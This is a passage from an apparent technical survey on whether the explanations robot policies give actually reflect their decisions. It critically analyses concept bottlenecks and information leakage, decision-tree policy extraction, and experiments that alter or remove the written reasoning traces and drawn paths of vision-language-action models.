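A version of Jacovi and Goldberg's experiment would need no interventions. A small classifier would predict the door's side from the names of the selected objects, first alone and then with the scores. A second classifier would receive the names of all the objects in the kitchen as a baseline, because toasters, for example, might be more common in kitchens with the door on the left. Only an advantage over that baseline would suggest that the selection itself carries information about the door's side.

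Running Grad-CAM on SIR itself would be a fairer use of the method than the published comparison. SIR's crop encoder is a convolutional network, so Grad-CAM could produce a map for the gripper's crop and show whether the gripper or the door behind it influenced the action. The experimenter could then blur only the door's pixels in that crop, leave the rest of the graph unchanged, and check whether the movement changes.

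A single score is unlikely to be enough to verify faithfulness. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) applied several faithfulness measures to graph networks with built-in explanations and found limitations in both the networks and the measures.

### Training without a code

Jethani and colleagues also propose REAL-X, a method to prevent codes. The predictor learns only from random subsets of features, while the selector learns to choose subsets from which the predictor does well. Since the predictor never learns from the selector's choices, the two cannot develop a code. On the digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy, slightly less than L2X, and EVAL-X correctly classified 86.7% of the images from REAL-X's selections.

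For SIR, this would mean training the action generator on random sets of objects. The robot's own nodes would have to stay in every set, because without them the generator would have no information about the arm's position. Many sets would lack the door, so the generator would train on many demonstrations in which the arm reached for something absent from its input. This could lower a success rate that is already below 20%. Training on random sets would also leave the crops unchanged, so a crop of the gripper that shows the door would still show it in sets that leave the door out.

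Jacovi and Goldberg suggest a different order, in which the model first makes its decision from the full input, then picks out part of the input as evidence, and finally checks that this part alone leads to the same decision. A robot policy could compute its movement from the full graph and then search for a few objects from which it would plan nearly the same movement. The selection couldn't influence the movement, because the policy would already have computed it. The selected objects would be enough to produce nearly the same movement, but the policy might have relied on others as well.

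## Concept layers and decision trees

SIR shows a reader the names of objects but passes its action generator vectors that nobody can read. A concept bottleneck replaces such vectors with a short list of numbers, each standing for a statement in plain words. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as a network of the form

ŷ = f(g(x)).

Here g turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into scores for concepts such as "bone spurs", and f turns those scores alone into a prediction, such as the severity of arthritis. A robot version might first predict scores for "gripper holds cup" and "door open", then choose its action from those two scores. A person who sees that a score is wrong can overwrite it and have f recompute the prediction.

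The two parts, g and f, can be trained in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once, with a weight λ that balances errors on the concepts against errors on the final answer. Koh and colleagues found that all three were about as accurate on the final answer as ordinary networks.

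### What a score of 0.73 can carry

Suppose a robot should carry a full cup at 10 cm/s and an empty one at 30 cm/s, and no concept mentions whether the cup is full. The network could give "gripper holds cup" a score of 0.73 when the cup is full and 0.93 when it is empty. If c is the score, f can then compute

speed = 100c − 63,

which gives exactly 10 and 30. A person reads "holds cup: yes" both times. That reading is correct, but it leaves out the fact that set the speed.

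Training on concept labels discourages this only mildly. The usual penalty for a true concept with score c is −ln c, which is 0.31 for a score of 0.73 and 0.07 for 0.93, or 0.19 on average if half the cups are full. With λ = 0.1, this adds 0.019 to the joint training loss, so the code lowers the total loss if it reduces the error in speed by more than that. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 would encode the same information with an average penalty of only 0.015 before weighting, and f would just need a steeper formula, 2000c − 1950. Under independent training, f cannot learn the code because it trains on the true labels, which are all 0 or 1.

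A score of 0.73 may also reflect only the network's uncertainty, for example because the cup is half hidden. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether this is the case.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a definition that separates the two. It uses mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A concept has task leakage when

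I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where Ĉ is the predicted score, C the true value and Y the target. While the robot holds a cup, the true value is always 1 and reveals nothing about the right speed. The score reveals one full bit if full and empty cups are equally common.

### Leakage findings and attempted remedies

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) showed that soft scores encode additional, unintended information, and described cases where this makes the final predictor harder to interpret. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021) applied post-hoc explanations to the concepts and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Either fault can occur without the other, so a score based on the right part of the image can still encode unintended information.

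The bluntest remedy for codes is a hard bottleneck, which rounds every score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. In the cup example, 0.73 and 0.93 both become 1, so the robot can't slow down for full cups until somebody adds "cup is full" to the list of concepts. A network could still signal a full cup by switching an unimportant concept such as "plate visible" on or off, but a reader could then see that the displayed value is false.

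Concept embedding models instead give each concept a whole vector. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this tends to amplify leakage. It also uses information theory to distinguish sufficient representations, which keep everything about the concept, from minimal ones, which keep nothing else. High accuracy on concept labels is evidence that a representation is sufficient, but not that it is minimal.

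A model that bypasses its concepts completely can still get a nearly perfect leakage score. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four architectures on leakage, which is how much more their predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concept values do. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, the embedding model 0.098 and a probabilistic version 0.108, each from a single training run. ECBM scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

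Some robot policies have the same structure. In *HiMaCon* (2025), one network encodes the observation and the task description as a hidden vector, which a concept predictor and an action decoder both take as input. Learning to predict concepts may well improve the vector, but the action decoder never receives the predicted concepts, so overwriting them can't change how the arm moves. This corresponds to w = 0 in the toy door policy.

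### Is the concept read from the right part of the image?

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) trained a concept bottleneck on the simulated tasks of LIBERO-90. It predicted concepts such as "wine glass" and "grasped" with a mean accuracy of 91.9% on held-out data, although objects were often small or hidden. But accuracy does not measure which part of the image a network used, so a network could predict "wine glass" by recognising a kitchen in which wine glasses always appear. A network that always predicts "no" would also be 92% accurate on a concept that is true in only 8% of images.

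In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite two 2023 studies that agree with Margeloiu and colleagues that concepts rarely match distinct image regions, and they try to build each concept's location into the model. A small convolution produces a map for each concept, and an attention module combines these maps with a summary of the whole image to give the concept scores.

SL-CBM was tested on RIVAL-10, a set of photographs with outlines of 18 visual attributes. About 45% of the area marked by its concept maps lay inside the correct outline, compared with 39% for the best earlier model. The earlier model scored slightly higher, 17% to 16%, on the usual overlap measure, which also penalises a map for missing part of the attribute. The comparison is a little uneven because the earlier models' maps came from Grad-CAM. SL-CBM also feeds a summary of the whole image into each concept's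 score, so the score can still depend on parts of the image outside the concept's map.

### ConceptTree: choosing the next skill

In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied concepts to a real robot arm with four household jobs: storing fruit and snacks, heating bread, preparing a cola with ice, and brewing coffee. Each job is a fixed sequence of 7 to 11 skills, such as "open microwave" or "move bread to plate". Before each step, the system uses one image from a side camera to pick the next skill.

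A language model proposed a list of concepts for each job from the task description, the available skills and the correct sequence, and the researchers removed unsuitable entries, which left between 11 and 21. GPT-5.1, rather than a person, then marked each concept as true or false in the recorded images. To save queries, it labelled only the first image after each skill began, and the researchers copied those labels to the next 49 images, about five seconds of video. For the bread job, the labels for all 1,750 images therefore came from 35 of them. The researchers instructed GPT-5.1 to answer 0 whenever it was uncertain, so a 0 can mean either "false" or "hard to see".

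In the concept layer, a frozen image network turns the picture into 512 numbers, and one learned linear layer turns those into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. A decision tree then tests one score at a time, such as whether "bread inside microwave" is at most 0.578, and each result leads to another test or to a skill. The researchers allowed at most seven tests in a row, and the average was between 3.2 and 5.8. In the version with history, the tree also receives the scores from the previous step. The bread task needs them because the robot opens and closes the microwave twice.

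The tree only chooses the skill. Separate neural controllers, trained with human demonstrations and corrections, use their own camera input to turn "move bread to plate" into motion. If the gripper crushes the bread, the tree's path explains why the robot was moving the bread but not how it gripped it.

The table shows the completion rate with history, the share of the sequence that a method got right before its first wrong choice.

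| Job | Skills in sequence | ConceptTree (%) | Same concepts, linear classifier (%) | Vision-language model alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit and snacks | 9 | 94.9 | 100.0 | 43.1 |
| Heating bread | 7 | 84.6 | 79.7 | 68.0 |
| Cola | 9 | 95.1 | 87.3 | 19.6 |
| Coffee | 11 | 37.1 | 18.2 | 5.5 |

Without history, ConceptTree fell to 35.7% on the bread task. The coffee figure varies a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

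These figures measure how well each method chose skills, not how often the robot finished the task. When a method chose the wrong skill, the researchers recorded the error and ran the correct skill instead, so mistakes did not affect later steps. The figures also leave out controller failures. Wen and colleagues put the controllers' success above 90% per skill, and at exactly 90%, a robot that always chose correctly would complete all seven steps of the bread job only 48% of the time. The skills also always come in the same order, so a program that ignored the camera and counted steps would score 100%. High completion is therefore weak evidence that the concepts track the scene.

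### Changing a concept by hand

Wen and colleagues intervened on concepts in one example from each task. In one, the bread was already in the microwave, but the decision tree selected opening the door instead of closing it. The score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the threshold of 0.578. When they set the score to 1.0 and changed nothing else, the tree selected the correct action, "close microwave".

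This shows that the choice of skill depends on the score, but the tree's design already guarantees that the skill follows from the scores on the path. That is a stronger guarantee than SIR offers. Wen and colleagues picked the concept to edit by finding where the wrong path split from the nearest path to the right skill, so we can't estimate from the four examples how often a single correction is enough.

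The example also shows why the label needs testing. Most people would read a score of 0.555 as "probably yes", but the tree treats it as "no". For "cabinet door open" in another example, the threshold is 0.29, so a score of 0.4 counts as open. Training puts each threshold where it best separates the skills in the training data, which need not be where the statement becomes true.

Training rewards the concept layer for matching GPT-5.1's labels and for making the right skill easy to predict from its scores. Raising the weight on this second goal from 0 to 1 lifted completion on the coffee job from 44.0% to 80.4%, with the best tree depth chosen for each weight. On the cola job, completion fell from 95.3% at a weight of 0.05 to 73.8% at 0.5, and Wen and colleagues suspect that a strong weight can "over-distort the concept space". The concept labels stayed the same throughout, so the scores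 on the coffee job must have gained information about the skill. They may have become more accurate on the concepts that matter for choosing a skill, or they may have begun to leak.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before fitting the tree would help show whether the tree relies on which statements are true or on extra information in the intermediate scores. If task completion hardly changed, the tree would be relying on the statements. In the recorded sequences, "bread inside microwave" is true at the same steps every time, so the layer could have learned any visual cue that marks those steps. Staging scenes out of order would help test this, for example with the bread still on the table but everything else as it looks halfway through the task.

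### A tree that is the policy and a tree that imitates one

In ConceptTree, the decision tree itself picks the skill. Many other trees are trained to copy a neural policy, and the best-known method for this is VIPER, introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018).

VIPER starts from a trained policy, the teacher, and an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in state s. It collects states by running the teacher in the first round and the latest tree in later rounds, and labels every state with the action the teacher would take. It adds these labeled states to the earlier data and fits a new tree to a weighted sample of the combined data. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the best tree. Later rounds run the tree because its mistakes lead to states the teacher would never reach.

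The weight of a state is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the value of following the teacher. If the teacher's action is worth 10 and the worst action 9, the weight is 1. If the worst action would drop the cup and is worth −90, the weight is 100. The tree therefore learns the costly decisions first and may disagree with the teacher where little is at stake.

If an engineer replaces the network with the tree, the tree is the policy, and its rules are the rules the robot follows. If the network still controls the robot and the tree only describes the network's behavior, the tree is a post-hoc explanation with the weakness that Rudin described. It then needs high fidelity, meaning that it picks the same action as the network in as many states as possible.

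Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that VIPER's weighting favours reward over agreement with the teacher. On one task in the video game StarCraft II, they found that VIPER's explanations succeeded only about 40% of the time. Their method subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the teacher's and the tree's action probabilities. They report better agreement and better play on three StarCraft tasks, but concede that matching outputs would not make the tree equivalent to the teacher.

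Tree size is another limit. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one can always trace the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but that no person could work through a deep tree unaided. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) optimises a tree directly, without a teacher, because VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. A more basic obstacle for robot arms is that VIPER needs a short list of discrete actions, while most of the policies in earlier sections output continuous movements.

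### What 95% agreement leaves open

Suppose a robot could encounter 10,000 different states but visited only 1,000 of them, and a decision tree agrees with the robot's neural policy in 950 of those. Agreement across all 10,000 states could be as low as 9.5%, if the tree disagrees with the policy in all 9,000 unvisited states, or as high as 99.5%, if it agrees in all of them. Data from the visited states cannot narrow this range without an assumption about how the unvisited states resemble them.

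Even on the visited states, average agreement can be high when the tree gets important decisions wrong. If the policy closes the gripper in 50 of the 1,000 states, a tree that never closes it but matches the policy in every other state scores 95%, even though its explanation of the robot's behavior leaves out grasping. If the tree has a 95% chance of matching the policy at each step and errors are independent, it has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of matching the policy for 50 steps in a row.

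People usually want an explanation after something unusual has happened, such as a child's toy on the floor or a cup in the wrong place, and a robot has seldom visited such states. A better test would create them deliberately. An experimenter could move the cup, give the tree and the policy the same new state, and check whether both change their action in the same way. If the policy's action depends on where the cup is and the tree's depends on where the plate beside it is, the two agreed on the original data because cups and plates stood together.

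### Trees fitted to single neurons

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2023), Wang, Xiao and colleagues fitted decision trees to the neurons inside a policy instead of to its actions. They studied small networks, with 4 to 20 interpreted neurons, that balanced a pendulum, made a simulated two-legged cheetah run, or steered a simulated car from camera images.

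For each neuron, they fitted a tree that predicts its response from facts about the world, such as the car's distance d from the centre of the lane. Each path through the tree is a rule, for example "d is above 0.1 and the car points to the right", and they treat each rule as a strategy. They then asked how separately the neurons encode the strategies, using three scores:

- **Variance** measures how much a neuron's response varies while one strategy is active, averaged over strategies and neurons. Lower is better.
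- **Mutual information gap** compares neurons. For a strategy P, it takes the information that the best neuron carries about P, subtracts what the second-best carries, and divides by the entropy of P, the number of bits needed to specify whether P is active. With 0.8 bits, 0.3 bits and an entropy of 1, the gap is 0.5.
- **Modularity** compares strategies for one neuron. It is 1 minus the average squared information about the other strategies, divided by the squared information about the neuron's best one.

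Wang and colleagues also correct the last two scores for overlap between strategies, since strategies such as "moving fast" and "moving slowly" are already related. A neuron can score high on modularity even if it carries information about several strategies. For example, a neuron with 0.8 bits about its best strategy and 0.2 bits about each of the others scores 1 − (0.2/0.8)² ≈ 0.94. Every network in the study averaged above 0.9.

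Neural circuit policies (NCPs), which have sparse wiring, had the largest information gap on all three tasks. In driving, they scored 0.39 and the other five designs scored between 0.14 and 0.20. Networks with larger gaps also tended to have fewer and shorter rules, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.77 in driving and 0.42 to 0.51 on the other tasks. These are only correlations, and the gap and the number of rules come from the same trees. The driving figures compare six networks, too few for a rank correlation below about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

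The true state may be unavailable on a real robot, so Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to infer the active rule from the neuron's response alone. In the NCP driving policy, only 60% of the inferred conditions held for the car's actual state, and for the pendulum 47% did.

Wang and colleagues did run an intervention experiment, on an NCP driving policy with eight neurons. They first predicted from the neurons' decision trees that three of them mattered little, since two responded mainly to speed and the third had a tree with no branches. They then removed each neuron in turn and measured how much of the route the car covered without crashing. The car covered at least 97% of the route when any one of those three was removed, but between 3% and 29% when any one of the other five was.

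That is good evidence that the trees can pick out dispensable neurons, at least in this network. It doesn't confirm the rules for the other five, because removing a neuron only shows whether the car can drive without it. To test a rule such as "the car is to the right of the lane centre", an experimenter could set the neuron's response to its typical value for that situation while the car is in the middle of the lane. If the rule is right, the car should steer left.

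Wang and colleagues also showed ten people the camera image and the rules, then asked them to choose between two steering angles. The participants chose the policy's actual angle 65% of the time for NCPs and 60% for the other networks, while guessing would give 50%. But most people can tell which way to steer from a picture of a road, and nobody was tested with the image alone, so the study can't show how much the rules helped.

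## Whether actions follow the plan a robot writes or draws

A concept layer can express only the statements on its list, but a VLA contains a language model, so it can write a plan in ordinary sentences before it acts. A reader can understand "move to the corn, then grasp it" without knowing about scores or thresholds. People can also easily edit the plan and watch whether the arm does something different. Several research groups have tried this test or a similar one.

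### Embodied chain of thought

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues brought written reasoning to VLAs with ECoT (*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2024), a policy that writes a reasoning trace before its action at every control step. The trace restates the task, lays out a plan, picks the current subtask, and gives a low-level movement command, the gripper's position in the image and a bounding box for each visible object. In an example from *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), the plan is to move to some corn, then grasp and lift it. The subtask line includes a reason for moving to the corn: the robot has not grasped it yet.

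The people who recorded the demonstrations left no notes about their reasons, so Zawalski and colleagues used other pretrained models to write traces for the recordings. They put each trace before the recorded action and trained the policy to predict the whole sequence, one token at a time. The training traces are plausible from the start because a model wrote them to fit movements that people had already made. Training penalises text that differs from these traces and actions that differ from the demonstration, but it doesn't penalise an action for ignoring the text.

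ECoT has no bottleneck either, because the network can draw on any of the image, the instruction and the trace when it predicts the action. The design guarantees only that the trace is written before the action and is available when the network predicts it. Zawalski and colleagues concede that the policy could state a plan and then deviate from it.

Zawalski and colleagues report that ECoT raised the success rate of OpenVLA, the policy it builds on, by 28 percentage points on difficult generalisation tests, without any new demonstrations. In Foutter and colleagues' terms, this makes ECoT's reasoning trace functional but not necessarily faithful.

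### Correcting the trace

On the hardest tasks in the evaluation, ECoT succeeded in 32% of trials. Zawalski and colleagues then let a person give feedback in everyday language once per episode. ChatGPT rewrote the trace to reflect the feedback, and the policy kept the rewritten text for five steps. The success rate rose to 80%.

A gain that large makes it unlikely that the action ignores the text, but it doesn't show how much of the movement the text controls. Suppose the robot reaches for a spoon when it should take a screwdriver, and the person points this out. The corrected sentence is true of the scene, so the image and the text now both indicate the screwdriver, and the arm may succeed partly because the wrong sentence is gone. A false correction would make the text conflict with the image.

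The corrected policy did better than OpenVLA and RT-2-X even when those two received modified instructions. This suggests that an extra hint in words would not have helped as much by itself, but the comparison is between different networks. A closer control would give ECoT the same feedback through its instruction while keeping the old trace fixed.

### Cutting the trace short

In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make such policies faster. ECoT took about five seconds per step on their hardware, and much of that time went into writing text that hardly changed. Across 1,110 recorded episodes, an average of only 8.4% of the plan differed from one step to the next. Fast ECoT therefore reuses old text. To check that reusing text had not made the traces less faithful, Duan and colleagues introduced a measure they call action faithfulness.

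A full trace has N parts and ends in an action A. The experimenter stops the policy after the first i parts, forces it to output an action Aᵢ at once, and computes

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁,

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the two actions. Duan and colleagues interpret a large distance as evidence that the action depends on the parts that the policy had yet to write.

A large distance shows that the rest of the text would have changed the action, but not that its content made the difference. The change could come from cutting the trace off halfway, which makes it an unfamiliar input, especially for this policy, which Duan and colleagues fine-tuned only on complete traces. The measure also doesn't account for what the words mean.

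A small distance is also hard to interpret, because the effects of different parts of the text can cancel out. Suppose one component of the action is 10 with no text, 14 after the plan, and 10 after the list of objects. Then AF₀ is 0, although the plan moved the action by 4 and the list moved it back. The distance may also be small because the text and the image agree, as the display and the hidden copy do in the toy door policy when nobody interferes.

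Over 1,000 steps on LIBERO, when the policy wrote no reasoning at all, its actions were a notably small distance from those it took with the full trace. If the actions depended heavily on the text, removing the whole trace should have made that distance large. OpenVLA, the model Duan and colleagues started from, acts without writing anything, and they think the policy kept that ability. If so, it can go directly from image to action and produce nearly the same movement as with the full trace.

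The result also casts doubt on the larger distances for half-written traces, because the interruption itself may cause at least part of them. The policy came close to its final action with no text, but moved further away with some text.

Fast ECoT also changes which action a trace can explain. To save time, it writes every part of the trace and the action in parallel, using the text from the previous step as context. The action at step 24 therefore used the text from step 23, so the trace from step 24 can't have influenced it. An asynchronous version acts without waiting for new text, so it may use even older text. The asynchronous version's distances were generally smaller than ECoT's.

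Fast ECoT, which reuses earlier reasoning, and its asynchronous version both performed better than ECoT. Average success on four groups of LIBERO tasks was 70.3% for ECoT, 80.0% for Fast ECoT and 77.5% for the asynchronous version. Duan and colleagues suggest that reusing earlier reasoning smooths out inconsistencies between steps. A simpler possibility is that slightly outdated text does little harm because most of it would have stayed the same. Anyone investigating a particular movement has to look at the text the policy had when it acted, which may differ from the text on the screen.

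### Swapping the objects

Deleting text leaves the policy with less information but no conflicting information. Trinh, Azam and colleagues introduced conflicting information in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, the source of the 47.8-point figure quoted earlier. They used DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter policy that writes a short trace about the objects in the scene and the next motion, then outputs ten actions in a single pass. After ten simulation steps, it receives a new image and writes a new trace.

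The main experiment uses LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten simulated tasks that share one scene. Turning on the stove and putting the wine bottle on the rack start from the same tabletop, so the image doesn't show which task the policy should do. The policy can get the goal only from words, either the instruction or the trace.

The intervention changes which objects those words refer to. A program replaces every object name in a text with another from a list of 29, using the same replacement throughout. For example, "turn on the stove" becomes "turn on the cream cheese box". Trinh and colleagues applied this swap to the instruction, the trace, both or neither. They ran each of the four conditions for 600 episodes, with 20 episodes for each of ten tasks under each of three random seeds.

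| Condition | Instruction | Trace | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | The policy's own | 97.3 |
| B | Correct | The policy's own, with names swapped | 76.5 |
| C | Names swapped | The policy's own, based on the swapped instruction | 11.5 |
| D | Names swapped, same as C | Correct trace inserted | 59.3 |

In condition D, the experimenters first ran the policy with the correct instruction and the current image. They discarded the actions and gave the trace to a fresh run with the swapped instruction. They repeated this at every query, so the inserted text stayed current as the arm moved. The correct instruction could influence the actions only through that text.

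C and D differ only in the trace and in how the policy receives it. D did 47.8 points better than C, and all ten tasks improved. D would have done no better than C if the trace merely restated what the camera showed. If the replacement had no effect, each task would be as likely to get worse as to get better, and all ten would improve by chance once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 experiments, which is the p-value of 0.001 that Trinh and colleagues report. They registered this test before running condition D. The size of the average improvement is less certain than its direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.7 to 63.8 points.

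They had also registered the hypothesis that the trace, rather than the instruction, determines which object the policy acts on. They predicted that D would be 5 to 15 points below A, but it was 38.0 points below. They had decided beforehand to reject the hypothesis if this gap was at least as large as the drop caused by a wrong trace. A wrong trace with a correct instruction (condition B) reduced performance by 20.8 points, so they report the hypothesis as falsified.

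DeepThinkVLA has no random noise in this set-up, so the experiment avoids a problem that affects many robot tests. Trinh and colleagues ran the clean condition four times over 200 episodes on two machines, and every episode ended the same way each time.

### How much of the goal passes through the text

The instruction evidently affects the action without going through the trace, as the design allows, so the trace fails the mediation condition. If the action took its goal entirely from the trace, D would have matched A, since the trace is correct in both. B would also have done about as badly as C, since the trace is wrong in both, but it did 65.0 points better.

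How much credit the trace deserves depends on what else is correct. Correcting it adds 47.8 points when the instruction is wrong and 20.8 points when the instruction is right. Correcting the instruction adds 65.0 points when the trace is wrong and 38.0 when it is right. The Shapley calculation that Kim and Park applied to cameras and instructions averages over both orders:

trace: (47.8 + 20.8) / 2 = 34.3 points

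instruction: (65.0 + 38.0) / 2 = 51.5 points.

Together they make up the 85.8-point difference in success rate between C and A, and the trace accounts for about 40% of it. This figure does not measure the trace's share of the arm's movement, and it applies to one policy on ten tasks.

The trace's effect also varied widely between tasks. With a swapped instruction, inserting the correct trace raised success from 3.3% to 90.0% at turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10.0% at putting the wine bottle on the rack. For putting the bowl on top of the cabinet, the effect appeared in only one of two tests. A wrong trace did no harm when the instruction was correct (98.3% against 96.7%), but a correct trace raised success from 0% to 71.7% when the instruction was wrong. The first test alone would have suggested that the trace had no influence on this task.

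Condition B probably understates the text's influence, partly because the swap changes only names. In one run, the altered trace still placed the object at the right middle of the table, where the stove was, and ended with "Turn the knob on the cream cheese." The knob belongs to the stove, so even the wrong text contained hints about the right goal. In condition C, by contrast, the policy wrote its trace from a wrong instruction and had no correct goal to describe.

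The other reason is that most of the 29 names belong to objects that aren't in the scene. Trinh and colleagues watched five episodes of the stove task in condition B. The swapped traces mentioned a basket, a moka pot, milk and, in two episodes, cream cheese. Only the cream cheese was on the table. The robot went for it and failed in those two episodes, and turned on the stove in the other three. Five episodes of one task are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the policy falling back on its instruction when it can't find the object in the trace.

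### Limits of the swap experiment

In B and D, Trinh and colleagues inserted the trace by giving the policy the text in a separate pass, with the markers around the trace doubled, whereas in A and C the policy used its normal process. When they put one of the policy's own traces back through the altered route at a single moment, the first action changed by at most 0.024, compared with 0.092 for the largest component of its translation. They didn't measure the effect on whole episodes. The doubled markers contain no information about the goal, so they can't explain why D succeeded more often than C, but they could have changed the size of every difference between an inserted and a normal trace.

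The 47.8 points combine the effects of removing a wrong trace and adding a correct one. Testing an empty trace with the swapped instruction would separate the two. The 38.0 points may include harm to performance from having two contradictory texts in the context, as well as the influence of the instruction. Since the simulator scored only the original goal, a failed episode in B could mean that the arm pursued the wrong object or did something else.

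The name swap seems unlikely to do damage merely because the altered text is unfamiliar to the policy. Trinh and colleagues had previously tried six other ways of corrupting the trace, including shuffled sentences, reversed direction words and random tokens. The name swap did more damage than any of them, even though it produces fluent text and random tokens do not. This is what one would expect if the policy uses the names.

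The influence of the text also depends on the tasks. In earlier runs, swapping names in the trace lowered the score by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the three other groups of LIBERO tasks. In one of these groups, the robot always puts something into a basket, so most of the task is the same regardless of the text. In another, the scene almost always determines the task. The same network's trace can therefore be quite faithful about the goal on one group of tasks and nearly irrelevant on another.

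Other policies respond differently. According to Trinh and colleagues, corrupting or emptying CoTinyVLA's plan also lowers its success rate. They also cite an experiment that gave GraspVLA a trace from one task and an instruction from another. GraspVLA completed the trace's task in 94.2% of trials and the instruction's task in none, so its trace controlled the goal much more than DeepThinkVLA's did.

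### Policies that learn from traces but write none

If a policy does better because it works through its plan in writing, removing the writing should remove the benefit. Chen and colleagues tested this in a study of why reasoning helps robots. They considered three explanations. Predicting reasoning traces might teach the network to represent useful features, such as where the objects are. The traces might act as a scaffold during training, making the mapping from image to action easier to learn. Or longer text might give the network more computation before it acts.

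Their variants separate these explanations by changing how traces enter training. The most important variant, the dropout policy, learns to write a trace before its action, but some training examples omit the trace, so the policy can also act without one. The pre-trained policy learns to write traces first and then to act, never both together. In the table, the LIBERO-90 figures are averages over three versions of the 90 simulated tasks, with increasingly varied scenes. The Bridge figures come from a real arm.

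| Policy | Writes a trace when tested? | LIBERO-90 (%) | Bridge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VLA, no traces in training | No | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| ECoT | Yes | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Dropout | No | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Pre-trained on traces | No | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Traces and actions in separate training examples | No | 69.3 | not tested |
| Traces as input only, no training to write them | No | 70.3 | not tested |
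| 100 to 300 empty tokens in place of traces | No | 63.4 to 63.9 | not tested |

On LIBERO-90, the dropout policy kept 9.0 of ECoT's 9.2-point gain without writing any reasoning at test time, so almost all of the benefit came from training on reasoning traces. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tasks are narrow enough for the network to memorise the reasoning, since the plan for any one task hardly varies.

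On Bridge, which has much more varied training data, the dropout policy kept only 9.9 points of the 27.0-point gain. It scored 17.1 points below ECoT, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors that is unlikely to be due to chance. Without a trace, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. On the task of reaching for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, ECoT succeeded in 66.7% of trials and the dropout policy in 22.2%. Chen and colleagues show cases where the written trace puts a bounding box around an unfamiliar object that the robot then grasps correctly. The pre-trained policy kept 18.9 points of the gain, and its remaining deficit is only about 1.4 standard errors.

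Empty tokens lowered success, so extra computation probably does not explain the gain. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on a network of about one billion parameters, and a larger one might behave differently. The result is mildly encouraging for explanations, because if empty tokens had worked as well as real sentences, there would have been little reason to think that the sentences mattered.

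The LIBERO-90 result weakens the case for offering a trace as an explanation on such tasks, because the policy can evidently reach good actions without it. Trinh and colleagues cite a related argument that when a language model can't solve a task without written reasoning, the necessary computation has to appear in the text. This argument gives some assurance about traces on Bridge, but none on LIBERO-90, where the policy doesn't need the text.

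But a trace that a policy can do without may still influence its actions when it is there. Chen and colleagues measured what happens when the policy writes nothing, and Trinh and colleagues what happens when the text is wrong. DeepThinkVLA lost 20.8 points when the text contained wrong names, even though the instruction was correct. The two studies used different networks and tasks, and neither ran both tests on the same policy, which would show how much a policy's text can affect its actions even when the policy doesn't need it.

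Chen and colleagues also print traces from successful runs in which some details are incorrect or invented. Those details can't have been decisive, at least not in the way a reader would assume. So a trace may guide the choice of object while much of the rest of its text has little effect, and an average over the whole text would hide this difference.

### Paths drawn on the camera image

A sentence precise enough to guide a robot arm would be tedious to write and check, so *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the written plan with a drawn one. The policy, which now has a successor in *MolmoAct2* (2026), first generates 100 tokens that encode a coarse depth map d of the scene. It then generates a path τ of one to five points in the camera image, showing where the gripper should go, and finally the action a.

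With I for the image and T for the instruction, Lee and colleagues write the whole process as a product that amounts to

p(d, τ, a | I, T) = p(d | I, T) · p(τ | I, T, d) · p(a | I, T, d, τ).

The last factor also contains I and T, so the path is no more a bottleneck than ECoT's text. It could hardly be one, because it is flat and has at most five points, spread evenly from the current moment to the end of the episode. In Lee and colleagues' own dataset, an episode lasts 112 steps on average, which leaves about 28 steps between neighbouring points at the start. The policy must therefore use something other than the path to determine the next few centimetres of movement, the gripper's rotation and when to close it.

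Agreement between the drawn path and the robot's actions is weak evidence that the policy uses the path, because the training data derive both from the same movement. To label a demonstration, Lee and colleagues had a vision-language model point to the gripper in every frame and then joined up the points. The target path is thus the path the gripper took, and the target action is the next piece of that movement. A policy that learned to predict each separately from the image would appear to follow the path it drew, even though erasing the path would not change its actions.

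Lee and colleagues describe the path as editable, and a user can indeed steer the robot by drawing a line. But the line doesn't replace the path that the policy generated. It goes into the camera image as a visible overlay, and the policy then computes

p(a | I⁺, T),

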